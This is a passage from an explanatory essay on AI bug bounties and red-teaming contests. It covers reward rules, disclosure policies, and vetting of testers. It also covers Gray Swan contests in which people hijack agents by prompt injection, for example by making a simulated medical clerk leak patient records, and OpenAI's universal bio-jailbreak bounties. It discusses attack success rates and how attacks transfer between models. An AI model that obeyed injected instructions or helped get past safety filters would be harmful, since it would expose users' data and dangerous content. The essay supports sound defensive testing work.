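The conditions could also explain the low number of rewards. A hijack that works 30% of the time, a jailbreak and a flaw with no discrete repair may all earn nothing, so testers could know of many flaws that never appear in the count. Robust systems would also produce few rewards. OpenAI could help outsiders distinguish between these explanations by publishing the number of reports it received and the condition that each rejected report failed. If most failed because the attack didn't work, robust systems would be a much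 more plausible explanation. If most described real attacks with no discrete repair, the six rewards would be little evidence of safety.

Google has been more open about its results. In its first year of AI rewards, it received over 140 reports and paid more than $50,000, and about one report in six led a product team to take a protective step. That was close to the rate across its wider bounty program, so testers can evidently produce useful AI reports when the rules exclude the cases hardest to judge.

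The sums have since grown. According to heise's *Google*, the company paid $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025, including $390,000 through the programme it opened that October. SecurityWeek attributes the whole $890,000 to the AI programme. Neither figure can be fairly compared with OpenAI's safety bounty, because Google's AI rewards include security flaws that OpenAI would send to its separate security programme.

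Google promises in *Expanding Transparency* to publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn at least $10,000, once it has fixed the flaws they describe. It doesn't specify whether this includes its AI programme. A similar threshold at OpenAI would exclude every report to the safety bounty, which pays at most $7,500. Publishing only rewarded reports also wouldn't answer the complaint about rejections.

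### What 264 companies accept

OpenAI and Google are unusual in having detailed AI rules. Piao and colleagues sampled 264 companies from nine categories of AI product listed by Gartner, a market research firm, and collected 168 disclosure documents from them. They searched these for passages about AI and sorted 422 by theme. Two researchers independently sorted 100 of the passages and agreed closely (kappa of 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

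No channel for reporting flaws of any kind was found at 36% of the companies. The counts below come from the 48 companies that mentioned AI flaws.

| Kind of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without proper authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying or stealing a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 |
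| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Companies' reasons for excluding flaws are mostly about harm. Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, and only two, including OpenAI, said the flaws could not be patched.

A company whose published rules don't mention AI may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no AI rules but fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. The study therefore measures only what companies promise in public, and a tester who writes to a company could get a better or worse response than its rules suggest.

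Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 319 publicly reported incidents at companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems. News coverage probably exaggerates their share, since offensive chatbots are more newsworthy than quiet data leaks. Even so, typical bounty rules would give testers little reason to look for much of what the public complains about.

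Because policies differ, a tester whose attack works on several companies' models must work out which companies accept the flaw and fill in a different form for each. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations and then designed FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, to reduce this work. The tester first classifies the problem, which determines the later questions. The form has between 17 and 30 fields, six of them compulsory. The tester can download the finished report or send it in a machine-readable format to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once.

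FLARE-AI has a broader scope than the DEF CON exercise, whose organisers set a standard for one model at one event. It accepts reports of flaws in any AI system, including flaws that have not yet harmed anyone and flaws that no bounty covers. It treats whether someone should know about a flaw as separate from whether anyone will pay for it. A developer that receives such a report has no duty to offer a reward, and a tester who wants one would need to check the bounty's confidentiality rules before sharing the report widely.

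### When the flaw is a pattern

Bias is the hardest kind of flaw to fit into these conditions because a single output almost never proves it, the harm may be small for each person but large across a population, and there may be no single fix.

Suppose the bakery uses a model to screen job applications and it rejects a qualified woman. It might have rejected an identical man too. To find out, a tester could submit applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If the model accepts 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women, chance could easily explain the gap. If it accepts 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, chance is a fairly poor explanation, because a gap that large would appear only about 3% of the time if the model treated both groups alike. The finding that earns payment here is the comparison, which the tester has to design.

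*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* identifies five programmes that paid outsiders for such work between 2021 and 2024. All were time-limited contests run by American organisations, and the published prize pools ranged from $7,000 to $24,000. A contest avoids some of the difficulty of defining a valid finding, because judges can rank submissions without deciding exactly how serious a bias must be to count. However, a tester who submits a sound finding can earn nothing if several others are better.

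Twitter ran the first of these contests in 2021 to find harms caused by the model it used to crop pictures. Participants received the model and its code, and had a week to submit a written account of a harm along with the code and data needed to verify it. Four judges scored the entries with a published rubric. They gave more points for harms that occurred with natural images than for those that required doctored ones. They also gave more points for harms that were more severe or affected more people, and for better evidence. First place earned $3,500.

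The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI, objected to awarding points for the number of people affected. If judges multiply severity by that number, a mild harm to 10,000 users (2 × 10,000 = 20,000) scores higher than a grave one to 500 (10 × 500 = 5,000). Testers who want to win will then avoid looking for biases against small groups, such as transgender people. The group also criticised Twitter for withholding the winners' scores and for not rewarding the users who had first complained about the cropping. Twitter required entries to add substantially to its own analysis, so those users had to find a different problem to win a prize.

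A developer could reduce the bias against small groups by scoring harm per affected person, or by setting aside a prize for each group it is worried about. Either way, the developer must decide whose harms matter before testing starts.

### What a contracted brief can ask for

Under a contract, the developer pays for the search, so a result can be useful without meeting any of these conditions. Google seems to have reached a similar conclusion about jailbreaks. In 2024 it left them out of its bounty and planned to give specific researchers grants to explore them instead. It hoped the researchers would help it learn how to grade jailbreaks and recognise duplicates, which it would need to know before it could write bounty rules for them.

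The bakery could ask an expert to spend four days trying to hijack the purchasing assistant and to run each promising attack 100 times. An attack that works on 3% of runs would fail a 50% rule, but here the success rate is one of the things the bakery wants to learn. It could also ask the expert for rewordings of an attack it had already patched, which a bounty might reject as duplicates.

The brief can cover questions that call for judgement. A baker could read 200 of the chatbot's answers about allergies and mark the ones that might mislead a worried parent, even if no answer breaks a rule. She could recommend that the shop stop offering allergy advice, which might be the right response even though it isn't really a bug fix. She could also spend the fifth day investigating whatever had bothered her during the first four.

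The bakery still has to define what counts as finished work. If it only asks the expert to "spend a week looking for problems," she could hand in a page of impressions and be entitled to her fee. The brief should state how many attempts she must log for each threat, which settings she must record, and what she should do if she finds something urgent on the first morning.

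## Choosing who may test

A developer that wants something between an open bounty and a contract can ask people to apply or invite those whose work it already knows. The developer knows more about the testers in a smaller pool and can trust them with more, but it excludes people whose talent wouldn't show on an application form.

| Pool | Variety | Specialist knowledge | Speed | Dangerous content | Access |
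|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to all | Widest | A matter of luck | Many attempts within days | Suitable only if a successful attack yields nothing harmful | Usually the public product or a simulation |
| By application | Narrower | The developer can ask for it | Weeks to admit the first group, then quick | Known identities and secrecy agreements reduce the risk | Can include secret questions and test accounts |
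| Invited | Limited to people the developer or platform knows | Visible in earlier work | Quick if a list already exists | As above | Can include unreleased or unguarded models |
| Contracted | Narrowest | Matched to the threat model | Slow to arrange, then close contact with engineers | The contract can set handling rules | Can include prototypes and special configurations |

Lost variety is the hardest of these drawbacks to notice, because a developer never learns what the people it turned away would have found. The best evidence comes from open contests, whose organisers admit everyone and keep records.

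### Who succeeds in an open contest

In September 2024, Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, launched its Arena, a website where people compete for prizes by making AI models break their rules. According to Kahn, contestants beat some open models from Chinese labs within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever testers could usually beat them within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom a developer hiring security experts would probably never have considered.

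In March 2025 Gray Swan opened a month-long contest on attacking AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was the main sponsor and helped judge the entries. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports 1.8 million attacks on agents built from 22 models and placed in 44 simulated settings. In one setting, testers had to make an agent acting as a medical clerk reveal another patient's records. Just over 62,000 attacks (about 3.4%) succeeded, and testers beat every model on every type of task.

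Almost 2,000 people competed for a $171,800 prize pool, and Gray Swan (2025) paid 161 of them, about 8%. The top ten together received $53,712, or 31% of the pool. They had 8,955 successes on the leaderboard, which counted only one success per tester for each combination of model and task. These ten people, about half a percent of the testers, therefore produced at least 14% of all the successes.

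Five people tied for first place with 924 successes each, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. Since 924 is 21 × 44, they may well have beaten 21 of the 22 models on every task and run out of targets. If so, any one of them could have shown almost single-handedly that these agents could be broken. The other testers mostly added more ways of breaking them, which are more valuable to a developer that wants varied attacks to train against than to one that only wants to know whether its model can fail.

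The prize rules partly explain why so few people were paid. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists $86,000 for places on the leaderboards, $45,000 to divide among successful attacks, and $25,800 for the first person to beat a model on all of a week's tasks. Another $10,000 was for finding harmless requests that the agents refused. Testers who earned less than $100 had to carry the money over to a later contest, so some of the unpaid testers found flaws. Gray Swan also tried to keep the pool open to more people by offering $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to succeed, and by adding new tasks every week so that latecomers had a chance.

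*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, smaller contest. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes.

The leading 50 averaged roughly 4,800 attempts each, and the rest averaged 80. If the same people led in both attempts and successes, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else, roughly once in 31 tries, and their main advantage would be persistence. Skill could still matter, since people who do well early have more reason to continue, and the best testers may have spent more of their attempts on the hardest models. But a developer choosing testers should probably ask how much time candidates can give as well as what they know.

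Dziemian and colleagues also looked for attacks that worked on several tasks with only small changes, and found five families of them. Four of the families each came from a single tester, a different one for each family. One of these testers wrote an attack that worked on 21 of the contest's 41 tasks and against nine models. If the organisers had admitted a random half of the contestants, their chance of keeping all four testers would have been about one in sixteen (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). Vetting should do better than random selection, but the organisers would have to recognise these testers before they had found anything.

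One way around the problem is to recruit testers from an open contest. The top ten testers in the 2025 contest won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI, and Gray Swan now invites the best performers on the Arena to work on private engagements. The developer can then judge people by their attacks instead of their CVs. This method favours skills that a contest can score. For example, if a program scores each attack by checking whether an agent made a forbidden payment, the leaderboard won't show who could spot a mistake in a virology protocol.

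### Whether the pool is shrinking

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models. He argues that tricking a chatbot took little equipment, but attacking an agent takes more technical skill because it may involve planting text on a website and configuring a test environment.

Fredrikson has a financial interest in this claim, because Gray Swan sells developers access to its testers and a shortage would make them more valuable. But he also gave Kahn some reasons to doubt that the shortage is severe. The Arena's channel on Discord, a chat service, grew to about 15,000 people, though far fewer of them compete. It hasn't shrunk since, although he thinks it would have without a lot of work by the company. He believes that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience.

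The fall in attendance between the two contests is consistent with Fredrikson's view but doesn't establish it. The number of testers fell by about 77%, from almost 2,000 to 464, but the prize pool fell by the same proportion, from $171,800 to $40,000, so the smaller prizes could explain the whole drop. The later contest was also shorter and covered only prompt injection.

In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with beginners' challenges, training certificates and a contest on prompt injection with $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model made by Reflection AI, describes the contest as the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date. The description comes from a sponsor, but the targets do seem more realistic than before, because testers attack agents inside software that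 companies deploy. If several thousand people enter and most of the successes still come from a few dozen, Fredrikson's claim about capable testers will look stronger. A large turnout alone would not support the claim, because the prize money could explain it.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyse the later contest, gives another reason to keep running such contests. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that real attackers keep adapting to new defences, so testing a system with people competing to beat it gives a better idea of how it will hold up than testing it with a fixed list of old attacks. A small vetted pool can adapt too, but its members may keep returning to the methods that got them admitted.

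### Dangerous content and special access

A tester who beat the medical clerk in the 2025 contest got the records of an invented patient. The bakery could similarly put a made-up rye recipe into a copy of its chatbot and let the whole town attack it. This works well for data leaks and prompt injections, where the developer wants to know whether the system obeyed the attacker and can use a fake secret to find out.

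Agents need further precautions because a hijacked agent may act outside the test. Kahn reports that Gray Swan runs agents in sandboxes (sealed test environments) and has outside firms help check whether anything can escape. A person must also stay in charge of each agent, and Gray Swan bars contestants who ignore an agent that misbehaves.

Fake secrets are much less useful for testing safeguards against biological weapons. A classifier that looks for dangerous biology should not block a harmless substitute, so a realistic test needs real questions, and a successful tester gets real answers. If 2,000 strangers take part, the developer has to worry about what each of them might do with those answers. It has more control over 20 people whose names and employers it has checked, although those checks can't guarantee that none of them will leak anything.

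Access to unreleased models depends only partly on vetting. Several of the 22 models in the 2025 contest were unreleased. Contestants saw only code names, and Gray Swan could disqualify anyone who tried to identify a model. Gray Swan still kept seven of the models anonymous when it published the results, because their developers had asked it to. For the later contest, the organisers asked developers to switch off any extra filters around their models, so that the contest tested only the models' own resistance to attack.

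Vetting and secrecy agreements seem most justified when testers work on models without guardrails, because what they find could itself be dangerous. A developer may want such a test to learn what an attacker could do if every safeguard failed. Fredrikson told Kahn that every model on the public Arena has some guardrails, while Gray Swan's private contests sometimes use models without them.

Small pools also let testers and engineers work together. OpenAI gave UK AISI access to prototypes from May 2025 until after the releases of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 that summer. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations in response to the testers' findings. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to changes in the product. This would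 be hard to do with 2,000 contestants, because many of them would be attacking a version the engineers had already replaced.

### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI has combined a vetted pool of testers with payment by results. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened that July and invited people to look for a universal jailbreak in ChatGPT agent. A second round, on GPT-5, followed in September. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) required testers to find one prompt that got answers to ten questions on biological and chemical safety, starting from a new chat and without triggering OpenAI's moderation. It offered $25,000 to the first person to do this and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts.

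The next round, in April 2026, had five questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) again offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, but limited testing to the model in Codex Desktop, a coding application. If nobody found one, that would show little about GPT-5.5 in other products with different safeguards. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. GPT-5.5 stayed in scope until 27 July, after which only GPT-5.6 remained.

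OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Testers can look for a way past the safeguards without knowing much biology, because OpenAI supplies the questions and judges the answers. The vetting therefore does more to limit dangerous answers to trusted people than to secure expertise. A developer that wants to find harmful questions missing from its own set of questions needs biologists, and should probably pay them for their time.

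Vetting also delays the start. OpenAI opened applications to test GPT-5 on 25 August and started testing three weeks later, on 16 September, when the model was already in public use. A permanent programme avoids most of this delay for later models, since OpenAI already knows the testers. People who had applied for the GPT-5.5 round didn't have to apply again for GPT-5.6.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published results from any round. In July 2026 it doubled the reward without reporting whether anyone had won the old one. Perhaps nobody had, and OpenAI wanted to attract more effort. It may also have had too few good applicants, or decided that a jailbreak of a more capable model was worth more.

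Even if OpenAI announced a winner, the rounds would be hard to compare. Suppose a prompt has an 80% chance of getting a satisfactory answer to each question, and the chances are independent. It would succeed on all ten questions 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11) and on all five 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The prompt would be about three times as likely to pass the shorter test, unless OpenAI had also made the questions harder. So a win on GPT-5.5 after no wins on GPT-5 wouldn't show that the safeguards had become weaker.

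### What testers may publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both require testers in their jailbreak bounties to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, model replies, findings and communications. Testers can't publish the methods that beat the safeguards or the ones that failed.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) has more detailed terms. Testers may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need Anthropic's express permission to reveal the questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models, or the names of other testers. They also need permission to disclose a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic can use, share or publish anything they submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them.

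Ordinary security bounties and public contests have looser secrecy rules than the two biology programmes, neither of which sets a date when testers can speak publicly. OpenAI's security bounty has a 90-day target for disclosure, and contestants in the 2025 agent contest had to keep their attacks private only until 30 days after it ended.

### Legal protection

Attacking a company's computer system can be illegal, and trying to get weapons information from a chatbot normally breaks its terms of use. Many software bounties therefore offer a safe harbour, a written promise not to take legal action against testers who follow the rules.

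Anthropic's page on its programme doesn't promise a safe harbour. It offers accepted testers a free copy of its latest model with the live classifiers, for authorised red teaming only. Testers therefore have permission to attack this copy, but it's unclear what would happen to someone who broke the rules by mistake. OpenAI's application pages for the biology bounty don't mention a safe harbour either. The agreements that testers sign or the companies' general disclosure policies may include one, so applicants should ask to see the wording before they start.

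A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing a case, or another company from suing because a tester's hijacked agent reached its servers. It probably wouldn't protect a tester who broke the non-disclosure agreement, who would no longer be following the rules. The EU code's ban on retaliation covers the independent evaluators that developers must admit, and it's uncertain whether an ordinary bounty tester would count as one. Contestants on a site like the Arena run less risk, because they attack simulated systems through the organiser's website.

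### Should the results be secret?

The case for secrecy is strong when the findings are dangerous. A working jailbreak for biology could help someone cause harm, and the developer can't take it back once it is published. The test questions may be sensitive too, because they could show an attacker what the developer most wants to protect.

Unfixed flaws are another good reason to restrict who may test, because an attack on one company's model may also work on others. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their contest, and tried them on the other models. The attacks worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. A tester who published an attack on one company's model could therefore expose the customers of several other companies, which might not know about the attack.

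Neither argument fully justifies the terms OpenAI and Anthropic use. Anthropic's ban covers jailbreaks it has already fixed. Some could still work on other companies' models, but that risk is a reason to warn those companies and wait a few months, and it hardly justifies permanent silence. Secrecy also makes it harder to challenge a developer's decisions. Anthropic judges reports at its sole discretion, and a tester who thinks it wrongly rejected one can't show the evidence to anyone else.

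When only the developer can publish, the larger harm is to outsiders, who can't judge a clean result without knowing how many people seriously tried to find flaws. The developer can disclose that number only when it is impressive. Testers also can't build a public record, which they may need when the next developer asks about their experience.

The later Gray Swan contest offers a compromise. The organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on that developer's models and on open models, and gave the full set to UK AISI and CAISI. They publicly released the test environment and 95 attacks on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, none of which had worked on a closed model. Outsiders still have to trust the two government bodies, but those bodies have less reason than a developer to hide a bad result. A developer could make a similar arrangement for its own bounty if the government body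 can store the data securely.

There is much less reason to keep the basic numbers secret. OpenAI could publish how many testers it admitted, how many made a serious attempt, how many hours they spent, the best score out of five and the total it paid. None of this would help anyone make a weapon. News that a tester had reached four out of five might encourage attackers to try for the fifth, but OpenAI could wait to publish the score until it had withdrawn the model or replaced the safeguards.

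## Setting the reward

A skilled tester could usually do paid work instead, so a reward has to compete with a wage. OpenAI's biology bounty offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak. If a tester thinks 100 hours of work would give her a 2% chance of finding one, her expected reward is $1,000 (0.02 × $50,000), or $10 an hour. If a testing firm would pay her $100 an hour, her chance would have to be 20% for the bounty to match it.

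Most of the time she would earn nothing. If she made 50 such attempts, about two and a half years of full-time work, she would still have a 36% chance of never winning (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Someone with rent to pay might therefore want better odds than 20% before turning down the contract.

She can raise her expected hourly earnings by quitting early. Ten hours might be enough to show whether she has a promising approach. If she does, which happens one time in ten, working the other 90 hours gives her a 20% chance of success. Her overall chance is still 2%, but she works only 19 hours on average and expects about $53 an hour. Quitting early suits a developer that wants many quick looks at its system better than one that wants patient attacks.

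### What changes the tester's sum

Bounty programs usually pay only the first person to find a flaw, which lowers expected pay, especially when the flaw is easy to find. If 20 testers look for the same flaw and each has a 2% chance of finding it, each tester's expected pay falls from $10 an hour to about $8.30. If each has a 20% chance, it falls from $100 an hour to about $25. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang model this competition in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) and conclude that each tester puts in less effort as more people search for the same kind of flaw. Doubling the number of testers therefore less than doubles the total effort.

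Duplicates make up 30% to 40% of submissions to software bounties, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022), which also notes that a tester can spend weeks on a flaw that someone else reports first. Sridhar and Ng (2021) explain in *Hacking for good* that slow repairs lead to more duplicates, because others can keep finding a flaw until the developer fixes it. If nobody knows how to fix a weakness in a model, testers could keep finding it, unpaid, for as long as the model is in use.

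The advertised reward is also often a maximum. Google's reviewers set the final sum, adding bonuses or penalties for things like the quality of the report. OpenAI alone decides how serious a flaw is, although HotHardware's *OpenAI's Top Bug Bounty Skyrockets To $100K For Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) says the company explains any downgrade. Some programmes may pay part of a prize for a near miss, but testers can't count on this when the developer decides case by case.

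These discounts multiply. If our tester thinks her jailbreak has a 35% chance of being a duplicate, and expects reviewers to award half the advertised sum on average, her $10 an hour falls to $3.25. She would need a 62% chance of success to match the contract's pay.

Yet people enter bounties on terms like these, partly because they get more than money. Sridhar and Ng report that most of HackerOne's testers work part time and that 27% are full-time students. Finding a flaw in a famous product can impress an employer, and *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* describes reputation as an important motive among hackers. Early access to an unreleased model may also attract people. If our tester values the experience at $2,000 whether or not she succeeds, that adds $20 an hour, twice what the prize was worth to her before the discounts. A permanent secrecy agreement removes some of this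 value, and the developer may have to make up the difference in cash.

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, asked bounty testers how they choose programmes. Money ranked as the top benefit, but seven interviewees thought the published reward table was a poor guide to what they would earn. They cared more about how many bugs they expected to find, and about extras such as bonuses for well-written reports or a second payment for bypassing a fix. Three looked mainly at the rewards for low- and medium-severity bugs because they didn't expect to find a critical one, so doubling only the top reward would give them no reason to join.

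### What Google got for higher rewards

It is hard to tell what a higher reward achieves in most bounties because the rewards, products and testers all change together. The effect is easier to isolate than usual in Google's bounty, where the main rates had changed little since 2013. In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in the most sensitive targets from $31,337 to $101,010 and kept the rates for its least important targets about the same.

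*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examined 957 distinct bugs that 487 testers reported between January 2023 and December 2024. It compared them with 367 bugs from 199 testers in two other Google programmes, one on abuse and one on open-source software, whose posted rewards had not changed. The study excluded bugs from special grants and live events.

They first compared the monthly averages before and after the increase. They then used regression discontinuity, which meant fitting a trend line to each period and measuring the gap between the two lines at July 2024. A gap is better evidence of cause than a difference in averages, because steady growth that began before July would raise the later average without producing a gap. They also checked whether the trend became steeper and whether two separate lines fitted the data better than one.

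The study compares kinds of bug by their elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward Google actually paid. An elasticity of 1 means that paying 50% more brings 50% more bugs. The intervals below come from resampling the data 500 times. The top-tier counts and reward change are approximate because they were calculated from other figures in the study.

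| Kind of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in average reward | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Top tier (most sensitive targets) | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | about 124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| High merit (exceptional reports) | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |

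The very high elasticity of 7.24 is based on few bugs. Google received about six top-tier bugs in the 18 months before the increase and about 20 in the six months after it. That is good evidence of a strong response, but six bugs are too few to tell whether the true elasticity is nearer 3 or 30. Google also changed the categories in its reward table that July, so part of the rise could come from reviewers sorting bugs differently.

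The trend lines show a jump of 2.3 top-tier bugs a month at July 2024 (p = 0.03), which supports a real effect for that tier. The evidence for a jump in high-merit reports was weaker (p = 0.07), and there was no clear jump for all bugs together (p = 0.27). Google paid more than three times as much for each bug of high or critical severity and got only about 50% more of them.

Some of the gain in the top tier came from testers shifting their effort away from the middle tier. Ordinary Google applications' share of bugs fell from about 29% to 14%, or from roughly ten bugs a month to seven. Google may have welcomed this shift, but a smaller developer that raises one reward should expect testers to neglect the neighboring categories in its reward table.

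Each additional bug from the increase was also expensive, because Google paid the new rates for bugs it would have received anyway. Multiplying the monthly counts by the average rewards gives about $53,000 a month before the increase and $202,000 after. The extra $148,000 or so brought 13 more bugs, at roughly $11,500 each, while the average reward was still under $4,200.

### Veterans and newcomers

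Testers who had taken part before July 2024 accounted for much of the rise in top-tier and high-merit bugs. They had presumably been able to find such bugs all along, and higher rewards made the search worth their time.

The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, and most newcomers never found a valid bug. But a small group who arrived after the reward increase found more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had, including more of the valuable ones. The difference was not due to any one person. The most productive of them had not moved from Google's other programmes, though they may have come from other companies' bounties. If so, Google gained partly at those companies' expense, and a similar industry-wide increase would achieve less.

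Wang and colleagues suggest that two kinds of people report bugs. Professionals depend on the income and go where the pay is best, while incidental testers come across a flaw when using a product and report it if the reward makes writing it up worthwhile. If they are right, a developer could pay modestly for ordinary bugs and save its budget for those that only professionals find.

### How far the Google result shows cause

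Google did not assign the higher rewards at random, so something else that changed around July 2024 might explain the results. Google's products may have contained more serious bugs that summer, and news of the higher rewards may have drawn attention to the programme regardless of the amounts. In October Google moved its cloud products into a separate programme with similar rewards, and the publicity from that move could also have led to more bug reports. When Wang and colleagues excluded cloud bugs, the overall increase in bugs disappeared, but the increases in top-tier and high-merit bugs remained.

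The elasticities have another weakness, because the average reward depends on which bugs people happen to find. In the two comparison programmes, the average reward rose by 76% even though the posted rates stayed the same, so finding unusually high-paying bugs can look like an increase in the posted rates.

The study covers only six months after the change. Serious bugs can take months to find, so it may miss some of the effect. It may also reflect a temporary surge, since top-tier and high-merit bugs seemed to taper off later in 2025, perhaps because testers had already found the more accessible ones. By then AI tools for finding bugs were spreading and other companies had raised their rewards, so later data can't isolate the change's long-term effect. All the authors worked at Google and used its private records, which outsiders can't check.

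### Why most reports hardly respond to price

Sridhar and Ng's results seem at first to contradict Google's. They studied more than 50,000 valid reports to HackerOne programmes from August 2014 to January 2020 and estimated a median elasticity of only 0.1 to 0.2. The median programme received four valid reports a month, so doubling its rewards would bring it roughly one more report every two or three months.

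Popular programmes may pay differently from unpopular ones for many reasons. To control for fixed differences between programmes, Sridhar and Ng also compared each programme with itself over time, and the estimated effect of the reward changed little. They had no reliable data on how severe the bugs were or how much software each programme covered, and they think this probably made them underestimate the elasticity. Ng worked at HackerOne, which benefits if small companies believe they can run a cheap bounty.

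The two studies agree when all bugs are counted together, since Google's overall elasticity was 0.21. The difference comes from top-tier bugs. These were only about 7% of the bugs Google received even after the increase, so their number could grow tenfold without changing the total much. An elasticity for all reports mostly reflects ordinary bugs and the people who would have reported them anyway.

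HackerOne's programme managers similarly told Sridhar and Ng that beginners want exposure and care little about the price, while the best testers have other offers and compare rewards. A young company with a modest budget can therefore reasonably start with low rewards, but a steady flow of cheap reports does not show that those rewards are high enough to attract anyone who could do serious damage.

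A developer that does not know how much to pay for a hard flaw can keep raising the reward until someone claims it. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* describes a proposal in which the reward starts at a set level, grows steadily and goes to the first person to report the bug. The bakery might offer $500 for hijacking its purchasing assistant and add $100 every week. A tester who already knows how to do it has some reason to wait, but each week she risks losing the reward to a rival. The scheme works badly if she is confident that she has no rivals, which is more likely with the hardest flaws.

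### OpenAI's new rates

OpenAI changed several parts of its Security Bug Bounty at once on 2 November 2026. It had already raised the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, but almost nobody receives the maximum, so it is a poor guide to typical pay. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* calls the earlier rewards rather low compared with competitors' and cites a firm that received $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats.

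The November change mainly affected the rest of the reward table. According to Help Net Security, the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The base reward for exceptional findings remains $100,000, and bonuses can raise the total to about $172,000.

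The bonuses multiply one another. In OpenAI's example, the reward for an exceptional flaw starts at $100,000 and is multiplied by 1.30 because the flaw is in a new feature and by 1.15 for the quality of the report. A tester with high loyalty status receives $171,925, so the loyalty multiplier must also be 1.15 (100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 171,925). Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives a second example, a one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account, with a reward from $6,500 to $51,577. The upper figure is $30,000 with the same three bonuses, so a newcomer who found the same flaw in an old feature and wrote an ordinary report would get at most $30,000.

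Clubic reports that the 15% quality bonus can go to testers who supply a reproducible demonstration. The bonus adds $4,500 to a $30,000 reward, easily enough to justify another day's work, but only $75 to a $500 reward. It will therefore probably do little to improve minor reports, which may need the most improvement.

The loyalty programme has five tiers, with larger bonuses at higher tiers. After Google raised its rewards, its veterans found many of the valuable bugs, which is some support for rewarding people who stay. However, Google got that response by paying more for hard targets, without needing to pay more for long service. A loyalty bonus also pays newcomers less than veterans for the same finding, even though a developer would like to attract highly productive newcomers from rivals' programmes.

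Short campaigns, each with its own pool of bonus money, will cover newly launched features. This may be the most useful of the changes, because OpenAI can pay extra for testing in the areas that worry it most, then stop once the testing is done. OpenAI tried a version of this in spring 2025, when it doubled the reward range for certain access-control flaws from $200–$6,500 to $400–$13,000 for about five weeks.

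OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports awaiting a decision, and promised to pay the difference on bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. Without such a rule, testers who expected an increase would have a reason to delay reporting a serious flaw.

The new rates, which go up to $100,000, apply to security flaws, whereas OpenAI's safety bounty opened with a maximum of $7,500. A tester skilled in both fields would find the two top prizes equally attractive only if they thought a top safety finding was about 13 times easier to make than a top security finding.

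### Paying for time

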